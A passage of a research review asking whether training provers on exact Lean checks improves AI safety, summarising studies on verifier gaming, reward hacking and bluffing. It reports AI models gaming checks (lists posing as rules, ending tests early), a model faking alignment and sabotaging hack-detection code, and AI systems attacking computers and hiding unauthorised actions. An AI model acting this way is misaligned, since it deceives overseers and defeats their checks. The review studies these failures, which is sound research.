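As this training went on, people working under a time limit got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions and worse at judging the sneaky prover's. The helpful prover also became more accurate, but it gained less accuracy than a model rewarded only for correct answers, so readability carried a positive alignment tax in this setting.

A Lean reward resembles the condition that made solutions harder to check, since no part of it depends on whether a reader can follow the proof. This suggests that proofs will become less clear as training continues. The evidence so far is mixed, since DeepSeek-Prover-V2's small steps should help a reader but its repetitions don't.

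Learned judges, such as Ji and colleagues' reward model and DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier, can reward clarity. Neither is exact, so a developer who wants readable proofs may have to accept a reward that a policy can exploit.

An unreadable proof is less dangerous in Lean than in prose. Kirchner's sneaky prover could mislead people because their judgement was the final check, but Lean rejects a false proof even if people can't follow it. Unreadable Lean proofs mainly limit people's understanding. Readers may not learn why the theorem is true, and they are less likely to notice when a proof succeeds only because someone misstated an assumption.

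### An exact program can check the wrong thing

Of OpenAI's arguments, Lean best supports the third. A prover can earn reward for an invalid proof only if the checking software has a fault, like the one *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* describes in DeepSeek's case. Such faults are much rarer than the errors of a process reward model. But an exact rule can still allow plenty of reward hacking if it omits part of what the developers want.

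Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, used puzzles about toy trains. The model receives a description of each train's cars and its direction, east or west. It has to find a rule that explains the directions, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". A program then checks whether the rule gives the right direction for every train.

Models in the GPT-5 family sometimes submitted a list instead of a rule, such as "train 0 goes east, train 1 goes east", and so on. The list passes because every direction in it is right. In one answer, GPT-5 wrote "a train goes east if it has car 0_1", followed by alternatives ending in car 10_1. This has the form of a general rule, but it only names particular cars.

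Helff and colleagues caught these answers by renaming all the trains and cars while leaving their colours and other properties unchanged. A genuine rule still works after the renaming, but a list of names fails. They compared two copies of one model, trained in the same way except that one was rewarded using the original check and the other using this stricter one. The first copy's score on the original check increasingly exceeded its score on the stricter check, while the second copy's gap stayed near zero throughout training.

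The models tested produced more of these shortcuts on harder puzzles, with a total of 40 in the ten easier levels and 458 in the ten harder ones. GPT-5-mini also produced more when it used more computation, with none at its low reasoning setting, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Models that hadn't had this kind of reinforcement learning produced no shortcuts, but they differ from the others in many ways, so the paired training runs are better evidence that the reward was the cause. All of these results come from one set of puzzles.

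The original check made no errors on individual trains, but it was flawed because it didn't require a general rule. A misstated Lean theorem is flawed in a similar way, because it leaves out a condition someone intended.

### Cheating in training can spread

Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, gives reason to worry that awarding a prover full marks for a trivial theorem could do more harm than wasting some computation.

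In this study, published in November 2025, the researchers gave a model documents or prompts describing ways to cheat on programming tasks. One trick was to end the test program early so that it reported success. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on coding tasks that Anthropic had used in production and that could be passed with such tricks. The model learned to cheat, as expected.

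It also began misbehaving in ways that nobody had rewarded. It pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with people who had harmful purposes, and reasoned about harmful goals of its own. When the researchers asked it to write code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage that code in about 12% of attempts. Ordinary safety training on chat-style prompts made it behave well in similar chats, but it still misbehaved in tasks where it worked as an agent.

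This result favours rewards that are hard to hack, and preventing the cheating was one of the remedies that worked. If cheating on coding tests can make a model worse in general, then a task on which it can almost never cheat is safer to train on, and proving theorems in Lean is a strong candidate. But the benefit comes from replacing tasks that the model could have hacked. If a developer keeps the faulty coding tests, the model will still learn to cheat on them, however many Lean problems the developer adds.

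Another remedy in the study makes exact checking seem less essential. The researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. It kept cheating, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared. That misbehaviour was apparently linked to the model treating the cheating as wrong, so changing the instructions could remove much of the harm without a better checker.

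That also makes it hard to predict how learning a Lean exploit would affect a model. A prover that derives a theorem from contradictory assumptions is using a legitimate method of proof and may not pick up any wider habit from it. Deliberately triggering a bug in the checker is much closer to ending a test program early.

Even a perfect checker would only remove the opportunity to cheat during training. A model trained this way gets no practice in declining to cheat, and may behave no better than before when given a test it can cheat on. It may even get used to submitting anything that might work, since most Lean training penalizes a wrong proof no more than giving up.

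### When a checkable reward teaches a model to bluff

In some tasks, a program can confirm one answer but not the other. Suppose a model must decide whether some code has a bug. If it answers "buggy" and gives an input on which the code fails, a test can confirm that, but no amount of testing can confirm the answer "correct". Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, worked out when reinforcement learning teaches a model to answer "correct" when the code has a bug.

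Their reward pays an amount b for the answer that nobody checks and an amount r for a certificate that the checker accepts, such as an input that makes the code fail. On faulty code, the bluff always earns b. An honest attempt earns r only if its certificate is valid, which happens with probability p, so it earns p × r on average. Training strengthens answers that do better than the average of their group. The honest answer should therefore win out if

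p × r / b > 1

With b = 0.6 and p = 0.77, r has to be more than about 0.78.

Most of the experiments used logic puzzles instead of code because a program can generate and check the puzzles exactly. In each puzzle, the model is given some facts and rules and must decide whether a goal follows from them. The team deliberately gave a reward of 0.6 for answering "it follows" without a valid proof. To answer "it doesn't follow", the model had to list everything that does follow, and it received a reward of r if the checker accepted the list.

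In control runs, a random draw replaced the checker and gave "it doesn't follow" answers a reward of r 77% of the time, whether or not the list was valid. The starting model's lists were valid 77% of the time, so the average reward was the same at first under both methods. Honesty here means how often the model answers correctly when a goal doesn't follow. Ranges in the table cover several runs.

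| p × r / b at the start | r | Honesty with the checker | Honesty with the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.62 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 0.74 | 68–85% | 0–1% |
| 1.07 | 0.83 | 94–96% | 87% |
| 3.00 | 2.33 | 100% | 100% |

The simple rule predicts the first, third and fourth rows. It fails at 0.95, where bluffing initially earns slightly more reward, but every run with the checker ended mostly honest. The checker rewarded only valid lists, so training raised the share that were valid from 77% to about 86%. At that rate p × r / b is about 1.06, and honesty earns more reward. The lottery rewarded valid and invalid lists alike, so the lists didn't improve and the model stopped writing them.

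The race in the title is between bluffs crowding out honest attempts and the honest attempts getting better. It can be close, as in one of the runs at 0.95, which fell to 6% honest attempts before it recovered.

Rewarding the honest answer far more heavily can make a model worse at recognising bug-free code. Before training, two small coding models correctly recognised 80% and 74% of bug-free programs. After training with a p × r / b ratio of 3, they recognised only 45% and 52%, because learning to answer "buggy" about faulty code also made them more likely to give that answer about sound code. At a ratio of 2, the figures barely changed.

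Bottman and Oblomkov call the failure bluffing because the collapsed models' internal activity still distinguished goals that follow from goals that don't, though their answers no longer did. Before the reinforcement learning, they had fitted a simple classifier to the network's internal activity to separate the two kinds of goal. On the collapsed models, the same classifier still ranked a random pair of goals, one of each kind, correctly 92% to 99% of the time.

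Lean provers usually avoid this trap. On the logic puzzles, both answers can come with a certificate, and when the team rewarded only valid certificates, honesty stayed between 90% and 99.5%. AlphaProof is trained in much the same way. It learns from finished proofs and disproofs and gets no reward for a bare verdict. The closest reward Bottman and Oblomkov know of to their own certificate for a false claim is in *Learning to disprove*, where Li and colleagues reward a model for counterexamples that Lean has verified.

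The trap returns as soon as a developer pays for something that Lean can't confirm. Partial credit for a well-formed counterexample that the checker rejects is one case. Another is credit for admitting ignorance, which developers may want in order to discourage guessing. Suppose a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs λ. An attempt pays on average if

p − (1 − p) × λ > 0

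With a success rate of 70%, this means the penalty λ has to be below about 2.3. In a test on grade-school mathematics, a reward meant to make the model more honest about its limits set the penalty well above that level, and the model learned to answer "I don't know" to problems it could often have solved.

The evidence is limited. The models had between 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters, no run lasted more than 200 updates, and many settings had only one run. None of the experiments used Lean. The experiments measured honesty only on the kind of task the model was training on, so they don't show whether learning to bluff about puzzles makes a model less honest on other tasks, or whether rewarding it only for valid certificates makes it more honest there.

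### Does anything carry over from Lean to other work?

Anthropic's experiment shows that a bad reward can make a model behave badly far outside the training task. There isn't much reason to expect a good reward to improve behaviour just as widely. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Training on theorems doesn't aim at character at all, so it seems unlikely to do better.

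Some results on safety training are more encouraging. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 devised training methods against ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and flattery. The best methods reduced the misbehaviour they targeted, and the improvement carried over to a benchmark the agents hadn't trained against, to long test conversations and to models up to 4.7 times larger. But these results show only that training against deception reduces deception in new settings, and a prover's training contains no examples of deception to learn from.

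No published study seems to have tested a model's honesty, reward hacking or general conduct before and after training on Lean. Claims that exact step-by-step feedback makes a model itself safer therefore rest on argument alone, as OpenAI's did in 2023.

Indirect evidence indicates that skill at writing valid proofs doesn't rule out bad conduct. Claude models have written some of the largest Lean proofs in existence, but Lindsey reports that Claude and other AI systems have also attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. This doesn't show that training on Lean has no effect, because these models also trained on many other kinds of task and might have behaved worse without the Lean problems.

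A direct test would train several copies of one model on the same mathematics problems. One copy would learn from Lean's verdicts, one from final answers and one from a process reward model. A fourth could train with a version of Lean that has a known bug, to see whether exploiting the bug leads to other misbehaviour. Each copy would then get coding tasks with tests it could cheat on, questions it couldn't answer, and requests to report on its own failed work. This needn't be expensive, since each of Bottman and Oblomkov's runs used a single GPU, though models that small may not show the kind of spread to other misbehaviour that Anthropic found.
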